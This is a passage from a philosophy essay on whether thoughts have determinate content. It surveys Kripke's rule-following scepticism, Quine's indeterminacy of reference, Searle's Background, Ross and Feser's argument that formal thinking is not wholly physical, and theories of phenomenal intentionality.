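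The first is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you had read them, so you have no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replies that a glass is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay before it got there, so perhaps you are disposed to give the right answer for numbers you can't reach. In later work, Boghossian answers that the glass wouldn't have to be any different to break on Alpha Centauri, whereas you might need a brain the size of the universe to add those numbers. You would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with a brain that size, but that hardly shows that you have the potential to be world champion.

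The second problem is error. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry and says that 19 + 19 is 28. If her dispositions settle what she means, then she means some function other than addition and her answer is right. Jared Warren would count only the answers that people give steadily in normal conditions, when they are clear-headed. Critics reply that a clear-headed person who always gives the sum might still mean some other function and be getting it wrong. Warren could answer that meaning addition is just giving the sum in this way. But then Smith isn't making a mistake if she never carries even when she is clear-headed.

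The third problem is that what you are disposed to say doesn't settle what you should say, as a meaning does. Philosophers disagree about how strong this "should" is. Boghossian takes it to mean only that meaningful expressions have conditions of correct use, which would make the problem closely related to the problem of error.

Addition is also simpler than quaddition. Kripke replies that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about what you meant, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact about what you meant. David Lewis uses simplicity differently, through his idea that some candidates for reference are more natural than others. Someone who quadds does something different when the numbers get big, so quaddition is a less natural thing to intend. On this view, naturalness is part of what makes it true that you meant addition, rather than evidence that you did.

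Some critics object that people know what they mean without working it out from facts about naturalness. This objection isn't very strong, because if Putnam is right, Oscar knew that he was thinking about water without knowing the chemistry that helped determine what water was. Boghossian has a better objection, that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both mathematical functions and substances such as gold.

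If every candidate fails, then no fact makes "plus" mean addition. (James Ross later used Kripke's case to argue that exact thinking can't be a purely physical process.) Colin McGinn objected that Kripke had shown this only for words, not concepts. Boghossian replies that the argument applies to thoughts as well. If a mental state represents something, we can ask what makes it correct in some conditions and not in others, and the candidate answers are the same as before. The argument requires only that some state has the content, not that there is an inner language with a grammar.

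### Rabbits and painted leaves

W. V. O. Quine argued in 1960 that reference is indeterminate. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, retells his best-known example, in which a speaker of an unknown language points at a rabbit and says "gavagai" to a linguist. The word might mean "rabbit", but anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and at a brief stage in its life. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but first she would have to find and translate the speaker's word for "same". If she translates that word as "part of the same animal as", the speaker's answers fit the translation "rabbit part" just as well. Quine concludes that no fact makes one translation right, and he thinks the same holds for our own words.

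Demichelis compares this with an image classifier that learned to label snow as "wolf", because every wolf in its training photographs was standing in snow. The cases differ because a photograph of a wolf on grass would expose the classifier's mistake, whereas there is never a rabbit without rabbit parts. Quine also allows only evidence from observable behaviour, so anyone who thinks the speaker's thoughts could settle the word's meaning will say that he has left out the relevant facts. He can answer only by extending his argument to those thoughts.

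Charles Travis argues that even a sentence we fully understand can be true on one occasion and false on another, although neither its meaning nor the thing it describes has changed. In his story, Pia has a Japanese maple with russet leaves. She thinks leaves should be green, so she paints them green. When she then says "The leaves are green now", what she says is true. Later, a botanist phones because he needs green leaves for a study of their chemistry. If Pia offers him hers and says "The leaves are green", what she says is false.

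One response is that "green", like "I", has a rule that gives it a content, such as green on the surface or green by nature, in each setting. Travis doubts that any list of such contents would be complete, because people can always have new reasons to care about a leaf's colour.

In *Unshadowed Thought* (2000), Travis challenges the idea that Pia's thought settles what her words mean on each occasion. He denies that there are inner representations that allow only one understanding, and holds that whether someone counts as believing that the leaves are green also depends on the occasion for asking.

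This extension to thoughts is less convincing than the original case. Perhaps the truth of the sentence "Pia believes that the leaves are green" depends on the speaker's purposes, while Pia's own state stays the same. Her plans also narrow down what she is thinking. She picked up the brush because she wanted leaves that looked green, and she stopped when they did. A botanist's interest in pigments wouldn't change what she had wanted. But if her plans settle what she is thinking, her thought still depends on the context of her other mental states.

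### Searle's Network and Background

John Searle, the best-known defender of intrinsic intentionality, also thinks that thoughts depend on a context of this kind. He describes the content of a belief or intention by its conditions of satisfaction, meaning what would have to be the case for the belief to be true or the intention to succeed. In *Intentionality* (1983), he argues that a mental state has such conditions only in combination with many other mental states, which he calls the Network. For example, nobody can intend to run for president without beliefs about elections, governments and candidates.

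The Network is not enough to settle meaning either. If someone asks you to cut the grass, you know not to slice it like a cake, though "cut" has the same literal meaning in both cases. Adding beliefs about how to cut things to the Network wouldn't explain this, because those beliefs would need further beliefs about how to apply them, and so on. Searle ends the regress with the Background, his term for skills, habits and practices that don't represent anything. Jafarov traces the idea of the Background to these points about literal meaning, the Network and the regress, and to Searle's interest in physical skills.

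Searle can hold this view and still believe in intrinsic intentionality, because his sense of "intrinsic" amounts to "original". A person's beliefs and skills belong to that person, and Searle doesn't say that anyone has to interpret them. He also treats the Background as a feature of the mind. Other people and the physical world help produce it, but he thinks they matter only through their effects on the brain, so a brain in a vat could have the same Background.

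In the strict sense, though, a single belief of this kind doesn't have intrinsic intentionality, because its content depends on other things in the thinker's mind. This is a problem for the second step of the argument against machines, the claim that some thoughts are about their objects without any context. In his review of the book for the London Review of Books, Richard Rorty notes that Searle allows for more primitive states that might not need a Background. If thirst is one of them, it could still serve as an example for that step, but most beliefs couldn't.

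Searle also has to explain how two people in the same internal state can be thinking of different things. Suppose you are stroking a rabbit while your double on Twin Earth strokes an identical one. Searle says that your visual experience presents a rabbit as the cause of that very experience. Your double's experience has the same form, but it is a separate experience with a different cause, so each of you sees the right rabbit. Rorty asks whether it is legitimate to put a causal relation inside the experience. Even if it is, which rabbit fits your experience still depends on which one is in front of you.

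The Background probably would not satisfy Kripke's sceptic either. If Searle describes a skill as the ability to add, he assumes that the person means addition. If he describes it only as a tendency to produce certain answers, it raises the same problems as any other disposition.

Bilgrami (1998), in *Reference and Naturalism*, gives a different argument for the Network, directed against Jerry Fodor. Fodor thinks that a creature could have just one belief, since a mental symbol means horses because horses cause it, whatever else is in the mind. A variant of Kripke's story about Pierre is a problem for this view. A man hears of a pianist called Paderewski and a statesman called Paderewski, and doesn't realise that they are the same person, so he thinks both that Paderewski had musical talent and that Paderewski had none. Fodor would say that the man has two mental names for one person. Bilgrami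 replies that the only reason to count two names is that the man doesn't combine his beliefs about the pianist with his beliefs about the statesman. The number of names therefore depends on how he reasons, which depends on his other beliefs.

The argument shows that the way he thinks of Paderewski depends on the rest of his mind. It doesn't show that who he is thinking of also depends on it, so Fodor could still be right about reference.

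Rorty and the French philosopher Jacques Derrida put even more emphasis on context. Rorty questions whether there was ever a gap between mind and world for a theory of aboutness to bridge, and says that little depends on whether a thermostat literally believes that the room is too cold. Derrida, who had a well-known dispute with Searle in the 1970s, argues that people must be able to repeat any sign, quote it and move it into new contexts, and that no context completely fixes what it means. He applies this to speech and even experience as well as writing. But if a sign can mean something else in another context, that doesn't show that it has no definite meaning in this one. The bytes for "Cat!" are text in a text file, even though they could represent a number elsewhere. Rorty's doubts give us a reason to ask whether the debate is worth having, but they aren't an argument that thoughts lack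 content of their own.

### Do thinkers interpret their thoughts?

People interpret pictures and signposts, but they don't normally interpret their own beliefs. Nobody inspects the belief that it is raining and then works out that it is about rain. Boghossian adds that if there are symbols in the brain, we have no idea what they look like, so we can't intend them to mean anything.

Wittgenstein similarly concludes from the regress that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation, and that we see it in what people do when they follow the rule or go against it. John McDowell builds on this. He thinks Kripke's paradox arises only if we assume that whatever is in a person's mind needs an interpretation before anything can agree or conflict with it, and he rejects that assumption.

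This reply stops a regress about reading. But the sceptic can still ask, without mentioning readers, what makes a state about addition and not quaddition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point against Barry Stroud, who also thinks the paradox comes from a confused demand. Tim Crane similarly argues that Wittgenstein's method of examining how we talk about the mind doesn't dissolve the problems about aboutness.

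The claim that nothing has a definite meaning undermines itself. Boghossian considers the theory that all statements of the form "this sentence means such and such" are false. If they are, then no sentence means anything. But a sentence has to mean something to be false, so if the theory were true, those statements would not be false.

According to a subtler theory, statements about meaning aren't meant to state facts. Some philosophers think the same of statements about what is good. Boghossian argues that this theory needs a real difference between sentences that can be true and sentences that can't. But whether a sentence is true depends partly on what it means, so if there are no facts about meaning, there are no facts about that difference either.

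His argument shows at most that some things mean something, not that every thought has a perfectly exact content. For example, someone could consistently say that "plus" means a function that gives 125 for 68 and 57, but that there is no fact about what "plus" gives for numbers nobody could ever reach. The argument also leaves open where meaning comes from.

Boghossian thinks thoughts can explain the meaning of words, but he suspects that the content of thoughts is a basic fact that we can't explain in other terms. Kripke had called this view desperate, because it seems mysterious how a finite state of a finite mind could settle the right answer to infinitely many sums. Boghossian replies that this only restates what we already knew about thoughts with general contents, and isn't an argument against them. He admits that anyone who holds this view still has to explain how content affects behaviour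 and how we know our own thoughts.

If he is right, the general argument fails at its last step. No image or inner word fixes its own meaning, but it wouldn't follow that use or setting does, because the content could be a further fact about the thinker. But a basic fact needn't be intrinsic. McDowell also denies that we can explain meaning in more basic terms, yet he thinks meaning can exist only where people share a practice. Boghossian objects that McDowell gives no reason for requiring a community. If we can't analyse correctness in terms of what other people do, it isn't clear why other people are necessary.

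### Context without an interpreter

The regress is a reason to deny that thoughts depend on interpretation as the bytes for "Cat!" do, although the general argument may seem to imply that they do. Suppose that your thought is about addition only because someone else interprets it that way. Her interpretation is another thought. If it also needs an interpreter, and so does that interpreter's thought, and so on, then none of these thoughts ever gets any content to give to another. As Wittgenstein wrote, "every interpretation hangs in the air together with what it interprets".

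It doesn't help if thinkers interpret their own thoughts. Crispin Wright suggests that what a person means or intends is whatever she would judge it to be in ideal conditions. Boghossian objects that a judgement must have content before it can settle anything. People's judgements could perhaps determine what is fashionable, but they couldn't determine what all judgements are about.

The "sceptical solution" that Kripke finds in Wittgenstein comes closest to making meaning depend on interpreters. It accepts that no fact makes Jones mean addition by "plus", but lets us say that he does when his answers agree often enough with ours. Boghossian replies that agreement with us matters only if we are good at addition. If I were drunk and kept getting sums wrong, I would have no right to require Jones to agree with me. I am entitled to say that he means addition because he usually gives the correct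 sum, and that doesn't involve anyone else.

Other philosophers think meaning depends on other people but doesn't require them to interpret anyone. For Wittgenstein, a traveller can follow a signpost only where there is a custom of following signposts. Claudine Verheggen, drawing on Donald Davidson, argues that nobody could have a language or thoughts without having communicated with at least one other person about a world they share, because otherwise they could have no idea of being mistaken. On these views, meaning depends on a person's surroundings and history. A child may need parents or teachers to learn to add, but they don't have to interpret her later sums, many of which she will do in her head without telling anyone.

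## Does the exactness of logical and mathematical thought set it apart from physical processes?

Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact makes a person mean addition by "plus". The philosopher James Ross drew a different conclusion from the same puzzle. He thought it obvious that people add, so if no physical fact makes what they are doing addition, then adding can't be a purely physical process. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, argues roughly as follows:

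1. Formal thinking, such as adding or reasoning validly, is determinate.
2. No wholly physical process is determinate in this way.
3. So formal thinking is not a wholly physical process.

Edward Feser, the argument's main defender, calls something "determinate" if there is an objective fact about which of several possible meanings it has (*Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, 2017). This sense of the word has nothing to do with causes fixing their effects. Ross speaks of thinking that is "not indeterminate among incompossible forms". Two forms are incompossible if nothing can have both at once. Addition and quaddition, for example, are incompossible because they give different answers for some pairs of numbers.

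Suppose someone adds 9 and 7 and writes down 16. She has written the square of 4, but she hasn't squared anything. To square 4, Ross says, she has to think in the form *N* × *N* = *N*², which works for every number, including numbers too long for anyone to say. Similarly, a person who adds 11 and 11, unlike one who guesses 22, is doing something that would have given 44 if the numbers had been 22 and 22, barring mistakes. Addition is also more than the list of right answers, because a device that fetched each answer from a sealed envelope could produce the same list without adding.

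Ross's other main example is valid reasoning. "If it's Tuesday, the museum is closed; it's Tuesday; so the museum is closed" has the form logicians call modus ponens: if *p* then *q*; *p*; so *q*. The argument is valid because no argument of that form leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Ross infers that the reasoning must really have this form, because it wouldn't be valid if it fitted an invalid form equally well and nothing settled which form it had.

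### What it would cost to deny that people add

A critic could reply that people don't really add either, but only approximate addition. Ross calls the cost of this answer "astronomical", and Feser's (2013) *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* divides it into four parts. First, the claim that nobody has ever added is very hard to believe. Second, mathematics and logic consist of such thinking, and the sciences rely on both. Third, if nobody reasons validly, neither does the critic, who has therefore given us no good argument for the denial. Fourth, to deny that people add, the critic has to know what adding would be, which already requires a thought about one definite function.

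Peter Dillard, who has written two papers against Ross, disputes the point about validity. In *Ross revisited* (2014), quoted by Feser, he replies that whether a sentence in a formal language follows from others has no more to do with facts about human thinking than photosynthesis in ferns has to do with Tasmanian devils. That is true, but Ross asks whether anyone's *thinking* has a valid form, and the existence of valid forms doesn't answer that question.

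Dillard also borrows Quine's idea that we can say people add or reason, in a minimal sense, as long as what they say doesn't provoke stares and puzzled looks. Feser gives two good counterexamples. "Either 2 + 2 = 5 or the sky is blue; 2 + 2 isn't 5; so the sky is blue" is valid but puzzles beginners, while "If it's raining, the streets are wet; the streets are wet; so it's raining" is invalid but gets nods. A sceptic can also ask what the nods mean.

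### Why a calculator is said only to simulate adding

To support the claim about physical processes, Ross relies on Quine's rabbit, Kripke's quaddition and Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle. Goodman defined "grue" so that it applies to things before a certain time if they are green, and to things after it if they are blue. Before that time, all evidence that emeralds are green is equally evidence that they are grue. Ross compares this to drawing a curve through a finite set of points, where a different curve will always fit just as well.

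He then changes quaddition so that it differs from addition only for sums that a given machine would never reach before it wore out. Everything the machine ever does fits both functions. Running it for longer doesn't settle which function it computes, because we can move the point of difference further away. Ross says this is only an illustration, and that the indeterminacy is already there in each sum.

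Kripke's sceptic would say there is no fact about which of the two functions the machine computes. Ross thinks it follows that the machine computes neither, since to add is to compute addition rather than some incompatible function. On his view, a calculator only simulates adding, or "adds the way puppets walk", although it may give the right answer more reliably than we do.

Ross argues that addition can't be identical to what happens in a mechanical adding machine, because then an electronic one couldn't add. The natural reply is that addition is a pattern the two machines share, but Ross argues that whatever pattern they share also fits functions incompatible with addition.

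Ross accepts that nature contains definite structures, such as benzene rings and the molecular differences between cocaine and novocaine. But describing a benzene ring means mentioning the atoms that make it up, whereas he calls addition a pure function, which involves no particular material.

### Not knowing which function, or there being no fact

One objection in Dillard's *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011), according to Feser, is that Ross has confused what we can know with what is true. There may be a fact about which function a machine computes even if the evidence doesn't show it. Similarly, a particular dinosaur either sneezed on a particular morning or didn't, though nobody will ever find out which. Stainton (1995) remarks in *Indeterminacy, Opacity and the Identity Theory* that inferring that there is no fact because no test is conceivable "might raise some eyebrows".

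Ross invites the objection when he describes rival functions as equally "empirically adequate". A machine's past outputs are only a small part of the physical facts about it. An engineer can open the machine and look for a part that checks whether a number is 57 or more. A machine that quadds must have such a part, and an ordinary adding machine doesn't. The physical facts also include what the machine would have done with numbers that nobody entered. So the objection succeeds for quaddition as Kripke defined it.

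But Kripke gave a better argument about machines in unpublished lectures. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, takes it from an article by Jeff Buechner. Real machines jam, overheat and run out of space, and whether we count this as a malfunction depends on what we think the machine is supposed to compute.

Suppose a machine stores each answer in eight binary digits, so the largest number it can hold is 255. Given 200 + 100, it outputs 44, because it drops the 256 that doesn't fit. One engineer calls it an adding machine that has made an error. Another says it is correctly doing a kind of arithmetic that starts again from 0 after 255, as a clock starts again after twelve. They agree about every wire and about what the machine would do with any input, so if one of them is right, some other fact must make it so.

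Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, uses an even simpler device, a wire that passes on as many electrical pulses as it receives, unless it receives more than ten, in which case it passes on nothing. The computer scientist Edward Stabler, who designed the example as a reply to Kripke, says the wire computes the identity function, which gives back whatever number it receives. Ramos-Díaz asks why it doesn't compute "quidentity", which gives the same results up to ten but gives 0 for any larger number. Stabler answers that the wire would copy longer sequences too if it went on operating normally for long enough. But for a quidentity device, passing on nothing when it receives more than ten pulses is normal operation. Like Buechner, Ramos-Díaz concludes that Stabler has assumed what he set out to prove.

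These cases answer Dillard's objection, but they also show that Ross's claim about physical processes is too broad. The physical facts determine what the eight-digit machine would do with every pair of numbers it can accept, including that it turns 200 and 100 into 44. But the facts about its wiring and behaviour don't determine whether 44 is a mistake, or what the right answer would be for numbers the machine can't hold.

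Dillard's 2014 paper also has an example from biology, which Feser describes. "Schmitosis" is like mitosis, the ordinary division of a cell's nucleus, for an enormous number of divisions, after which it produces a different set of chromosomes. The lower-level physical facts may not settle which process a cell is going through. Dillard thinks there is still a physical fact about which one it is, though not one we could reduce to the lower-level facts. That someone means addition might be a physical fact of this kind too.

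Feser is willing to accept what Dillard says about cells, but he replies that the comparison is irrelevant because mitosis has no meaning. This reply isn't enough. If there can be physical facts beyond those about parts and outputs, then examining a machine's parts and outputs can't show that no physical fact settles what a process means. Feser needs a separate reason to think that none of these further facts could be about meaning.

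### The sceptic's attack on thoughts

Kripke's sceptical argument applies to machines, but it also covers thoughts as well as words, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. This seems to be a problem for Ross. If the argument is good, formal thinking isn't determinate and his first premise is false, but if it is bad, he can't use it to support his second premise.

Feser answers that the sceptic should have examined concepts rather than mental images and sensations. The sceptic shows that images and sensations don't settle what someone means. Ross would agree, because he belongs to a tradition going back to Aristotle that treats images and sensations as bodily and distinguishes them from concepts. For example, nobody can picture exactly 5,000,000 trees as opposed to 4,999,999, but the two numbers are equally easy to understand.

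Feser also thinks that to mean addition is to be in a basic state, a view Kripke called desperate. Kripke asked how a finite state could settle the answers to infinitely many sums. Feser thinks this question assumes that the state is separate from its meaning, as ink marks are from theirs. He compares concepts to what some medieval and later philosophers called formal signs, which have no nature except to be about something. The word "tree" could have meant something else or nothing, but on his view the concept of a tree could not. He adds that some signs must be like this, because otherwise each sign would need another to interpret it, without end.

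Perhaps he is right that meaning is basic, as Boghossian also suspects. But then it is hard to see what immateriality contributes. An immaterial state would also be a finite state of a finite mind, and calling it immaterial doesn't explain why it is about addition. If meaning can be a basic feature of an immaterial state, it might also be a basic feature of a brain process that has ordinary physical features too. Strict physicalists couldn't accept this, since they hold that the basic physical facts settle everything else, but many others could.

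The charge that Ross's critics refute themselves is strong against someone who says that no thought has any definite meaning, but weaker against the more modest view that our thoughts are definite except in cases nobody could ever reach. Suppose there is no fact about whether a woman's "if" has its ordinary meaning or one that differs only in sentences of more than a billion words. When she uses it to conclude that the museum is closed, her reasoning is valid either way, because both meanings give the same result for every argument short enough for anyone to state.

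Ross would reply that someone whose "plus" was definite only up to a point wouldn't be adding, because addition covers every number. But his argument that machines don't add relies on two functions that differ only on sums the machine will never reach. He therefore requires physical processes to be exact even in these cases, while his best argument that thought is exact doesn't show that thought meets the same standard.

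### Adding history and surroundings

Ross and Kripke mostly consider a machine or a brain by itself. According to Feser, Brian Leftow suggests that what the brain lacks might be present in "the brain plus its physical environment". An externalist would expect this, since examining only Oscar's brain wouldn't show whether he was thinking about H2O or XYZ.

Ross had already said that even the whole cosmos fits incompatible functions. Feser similarly treats a person and the rest of the universe as one enormous adding machine, and says we could still ask whether its next output was a malfunction. He also points out that Quine's linguist could observe the speaker's environment and still not be able to tell whether the speaker meant rabbits or rabbit parts. And he says there is no perfect triangle anywhere in the universe.

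The point about triangles is the weakest of these. Robert Pasnau has accused Thomas Aquinas of confusing what a thought is about with what the thought itself is like, as if someone thinking about a red sports car had to have a red thought. Feser denies that Ross makes this mistake, because Ross says that the thinking itself is determinate, not just the function it is about. But a symbol doesn't have to be a perfect triangle to stand for one, so we can infer little about what symbols can mean from the lack of perfect triangles. Feser argues more convincingly that something has to connect the symbol with triangles, and that causes alone don't explain how the concept of a three-angled figure differs from that of a three-sided one.

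History might help explain what counts as a malfunction. Suppose a heart beats two billion times and then stops. That description fits its behavior perfectly, and "keeps pumping" doesn't, but biologists count the stopping as a failure. Hearts exist today because the hearts of earlier animals pumped blood, and stopping played no part in that. This explanation requires no designer or interpreter. If it is right, physical facts can distinguish failure from success, as long as they include facts about the past.

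Feser, following Buechner, replies that natural selection can't pick out one program, because there will always be another with the same survival value. He also uses Putnam's example of a dog with a brain state that helps it get meat. The dog would be just as well fed by a vegetable substitute with the same taste and smell, so nothing makes the state represent meat in particular.

This reply is partly right. If people kept the habit of carrying digits because it gave correct totals, that would explain why forgetting to carry is an error. But it wouldn't distinguish addition from a function that differs only for numbers nobody has ever reached, because both would have been equally useful. One could add that the rival function needs an extra rule that has never affected a result, but whether this makes it the wrong function is again the question about naturalness.

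In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir agrees with Sprevak that having meaning is part of what makes something a computer. If so, we shouldn't expect a machine's wiring alone to determine what it computes, but we can't use computation to explain where the meaning comes from.

### If the argument were sound

Ross concludes only that some thinking is not *wholly* physical. He allows that thought may need a physical medium, such as speech. Feser therefore doesn't see the fact that brain damage impairs thinking as an objection. Damaging a written sentence can also stop it from conveying anything, even though its meaning isn't the same thing as the ink.

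The argument concerns logical and mathematical thought, not consciousness or intentionality in general. Feser says that a dog's desire for food is directed at the food, and that Aristotelians regard the desire as entirely material. The argument would apply to a thought about Paris only if Ross could extend it to all thinking. He tries to, arguing that any thought has a general form because someone else could have thought the same thing, but he admits that this is harder to make convincing.

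If Ross is right, no wholly physical machine adds numbers, however accurate its answers are. Ramos-Díaz leaves open whether something physical could follow a rule by also having capacities that aren't purely physical. The argument doesn't identify which things, other than human beings, have such capacities.

The argument from exactness also doesn't explain how thoughts get their content. Feser rejects the suggestion that God programmed the brain to add, because the meaning of our thoughts would then be in God and not in us. He thinks a thought of addition is about addition by its nature. That may be true, but it doesn't explain how a thought can be about addition.

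## Can conscious experience fix what a thought is about?

Some philosophers think consciousness can explain how a thought could be about something by its own nature. There is something it is like to see a red pen or understand a joke, and these philosophers hold that some mental states are about things simply because of what it is like to be in them. They call this phenomenal intentionality.

The idea that conscious experience fixes what a thought is about conflicts with a view popular in the late twentieth century, which Horgan and Tienson (2002) call separatism. On this view, pains and colour sensations have a feel but aren't about anything, while beliefs are about things but have no feel. If separatism is wrong, experience may fix what a thought is about, which inner words and images seem unable to do. Experience is also the most promising source of intrinsic intentionality in the strict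 sense, because what a headache is like seems to depend only on the person who has it.

### Seeing a lemon that isn't there

In *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, Loar imagines looking at a series of indistinguishable lemons, thinking "that's yellow" about each, and then learning that some were hallucinations. Some of his thoughts referred to a lemon and others to nothing, but he says they all presented their objects in the same way. Each experience purported to pick out an object, whether or not there was one. Loar calls this feature directedness. He thinks we can find it in experience itself, because nobody can attend to a purely visual sensation while ignoring that it seems to be of something.

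A good externalist reply is that even the hallucinated lemons look round and a certain distance away, so the experience represents properties, and a mind can represent properties only through causal connections with them. Loar answers that experience can be directed at kinds and properties as well as objects. Suppose he can recognise a species of elm by sight but doesn't know its name. He could have had the same concept in a world where the trees that look like this belong to another species. Loar thinks the same is true of shapes and distances, so a brain in a vat physically just like his own would conceive of them as he does. In his view, concepts of things with no characteristic look, such as the concept of a mother, are directed through their links with perceptual concepts.

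Loar nevertheless accepts that reference and truth depend on the thinker's surroundings. The brain in the vat conceives of distance as he does, but its concept doesn't refer to distance. They share only a manner of representing, which Loar compares to the style of a Picasso portrait. A portrait's style doesn't determine who sat for it. Similarly, a shared manner of representing may explain why a hallucination can seem just like seeing, but it doesn't determine when a thought is true.

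### The crooked picture

Horgan and Tienson argue that an experience by itself determines a condition for being accurate. They define phenomenal duplicates as two creatures whose experiences are exactly alike throughout their existence. One might be an ordinary person and the other a brain in a vat. Suppose both have the experience of seeing a picture that hangs crooked. Each one's experience is accurate only if a picture is hanging crooked in front of that creature. Both would also check this in the same way, for instance by seeming to hold a level against the frame.

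They extend this to beliefs, because accepting what you see also has a feel, and so does thinking that there is beer in the fridge. They say that any creature with the experience of believing that there is a crooked picture behind it therefore has that belief, at least if its mental life is rich enough.

Horgan and Tienson also argue that this content is internal. Objects affect our experience only by stimulating our senses, which affect it only by sending signals to the brain. If something else produced the same activity in the brain, the experience would be the same. So experience and any content it determines depend on the outside world only for their causes.

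They concede a good deal to externalists. Alfred and Bertrand look at different barns, and each says "That's an old barn." In one sense, the two statements have the same truth condition, that the speaker is looking at a real barn and it is old. In another sense, their truth conditions differ, because the age of Alfred's barn doesn't affect whether Bertrand is right. You can think about Bill Clinton, but a duplicate of you who has been deceived about everything has thoughts that feel the same and aren't about anyone. On this account, experience determines what someone would have to be like to be the person you have in mind, and your relations to the world determine who, if anyone, that is.

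So even if Horgan and Tienson are right, a thought of Paris doesn't refer to Paris intrinsically. Only the condition that a city would have to meet for the thought to refer to it is intrinsic to the thought. This condition is a kind of narrow content. Block and Stalnaker ask what has to stay the same when we imagine Oscar's thought in other surroundings, and this view suggests that it is his experience.

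Robert Wilson objects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), that intuitions about brains in vats are already theoretical, and that opponents are likely to reject them. Phenomenal externalists do reject them. They hold, as Pautz explains in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, that what an experience is like depends on which features of the environment the brain tracks. Horgan and Tienson's point about causes doesn't refute this view, because a thing's history can matter even when it leaves no physical difference. A mint can affect a coin only by shaping its metal, but a perfect copy of the coin is still a forgery. It is harder to believe that a headache could depend on history in this way. If experience did, though, content that came from it could be original without being intrinsic.

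### Is there an experience of thinking?

Unlike a crooked picture, democracy has no particular look. If experience is to determine the content of abstract thoughts, then thinking them must apparently involve an experience beyond images, inner speech and emotions. Philosophers call this cognitive phenomenology.

The usual evidence is pairs of experiences in which a person hears the same sounds but understands them differently. You can hear "Visiting relatives can be boring" as a remark about guests or about going to see them, and Horgan and Tienson say that the two experiences differ. Strawson, in *Consciousness & intentionality (and terminology)*, points out that people listen to a talk because they find it interesting, and that the sounds are not what interests them.

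Critics reply that differences in imagery or emotion could account for these cases. Angela Mendelovici suggests a case that avoids this reply. Suppose a woman wrongly uses "megagon", the word for a million-sided figure, to mean a thousand-sided one. Both figures look like circles. When she looks at a thousand-sided figure and thinks "that's a megagon", she probably has the same word and image in mind as you do when you look at a real megagon and think the same words. Any difference between the two experiences would therefore plausibly come from the thoughts. But people disagree about whether there is any difference, and Mendelovici thinks the experience of thinking is too limited to account for everything we ordinarily say people think.

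Wilson tried an experiment on himself. He had the thought that George Bush was president, and noticed sounds and images from a speech on CNN. Then he doodled, wandered around the room and had the same thought again, this time with "nothing distinctly Bush-like" about the experience. If his report is right, thoughts with the same content needn't feel the same. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, experience could still fix content if several different experiences can each be enough for the same content. But the report does count against the view that each content has one experience of its own.

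Pitt, in *The Phenomenology of Cognition*, has an argument that doesn't depend on comparing such reports:

1. We can normally tell which conscious thought we are having directly, without inferring it from anything.
2. We couldn't do this unless each kind of conscious thought had an experience of its own, unlike any other, that constituted its content.
3. So each kind of conscious thought has such an experience.

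The second premise is the doubtful one. Joseph Levine suggests that we may form accurate beliefs about what we are thinking without inference or any special experience. Pitt answers that this couldn't work without cognitive phenomenology.

Pautz objects by imagining people with the same bodies, behaviour, sensations and inner speech as ours, but without the extra experience of thinking. One of them sees a tomato, says inwardly "that's a round tomato" and, when asked, immediately says that he believes this. It is hard to deny that he knows what he is thinking. If he does, direct knowledge of one's thoughts doesn't require cognitive phenomenology.

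### The argument from definite content

George Graham, Horgan and Tienson think that experience can answer Quine and Kripke. In Pautz's reconstruction, their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. There are generally facts about what we think, for example that we are thinking about rabbits and not about undetached rabbit parts.
2. Quine and Kripke are right that the physical facts don't settle this.
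3. The only other thing that could settle it is the experience of thinking.
4. So the experience of thinking settles it.

In support, they say that thinking "Lo, a rabbit" feels different from thinking "Lo, a collection of undetached rabbit parts". Horgan and George Graham make a similar argument about what we mean by our words.

The argument resembles Ross's, which Horgan and Tienson cite with approval, and it has a similar drawback. If the physical facts don't settle what we are thinking, but our experience does, then they don't settle what we experience either. Graham, Horgan and Tienson recognise that their position may amount to dualism, the view that the mind is not wholly physical. Good reasons to reject dualism are therefore reasons to reject one of the premises.

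Pautz challenges all three. He objects to the second that Graham, Horgan and Tienson neither rule out the many physicalist answers to Quine and Kripke one by one nor show that all of them must fail.

Against the third, Pautz gives two alternatives. One is that content is a basic fact, as Boghossian suspects. Pautz prefers the other, that sensory experience makes our thoughts definite with the help of the functions that our mental states perform. Nobody has ruled this out by showing that the people he imagined, who have all our sensations but no experience of thinking, would have much less definite thoughts than we do.

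The first premise may be true of simple perceptual beliefs but not of beliefs about electrons or arithmetic. Horgan and Graham say it is just obvious that our thoughts generally have definite contents. Pautz replies that the people without cognitive phenomenology would say so too, and on Horgan and Graham's view they would be wrong. So we can't be certain that our thoughts have definite contents just because it seems obvious.

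If the two thoughts about rabbits feel different, that is evidence that they are different thoughts, but not yet that the first is about whole rabbits, since a follower of Quine would also reinterpret the phrase "undetached rabbit parts". Horgan and Tienson also have to say that the experience itself presents rabbits, not only that it differs from other experiences.

Pautz quotes Strawson's answer to how conscious experience could fix what a thought is about: "It just can." Pautz then considers what the experience of thinking that two plus two equals four might be. If it is just a certain pattern of brain activity, that pattern would be enough for the thought even if it were cut off from everything to do with counting, or if it played the role normally played by the thought that five plus five equals ten. Pautz finds this absurd. If the experience instead consists in what the pattern does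 and how it is connected with the world, then these functions and connections have to settle the content, and Quine's and Kripke's problems return.

The remaining option is that experiences have their contents as a basic fact. Horgan and Tienson seem to accept something like this. They say that the "hard problem" of consciousness, explaining why a physical state feels a particular way, includes explaining why it is directed at one thing rather than another. That may be so, but then they have told Kripke's sceptic where to look for the missing fact without explaining it.

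### Can an experience be taken in more than one way?

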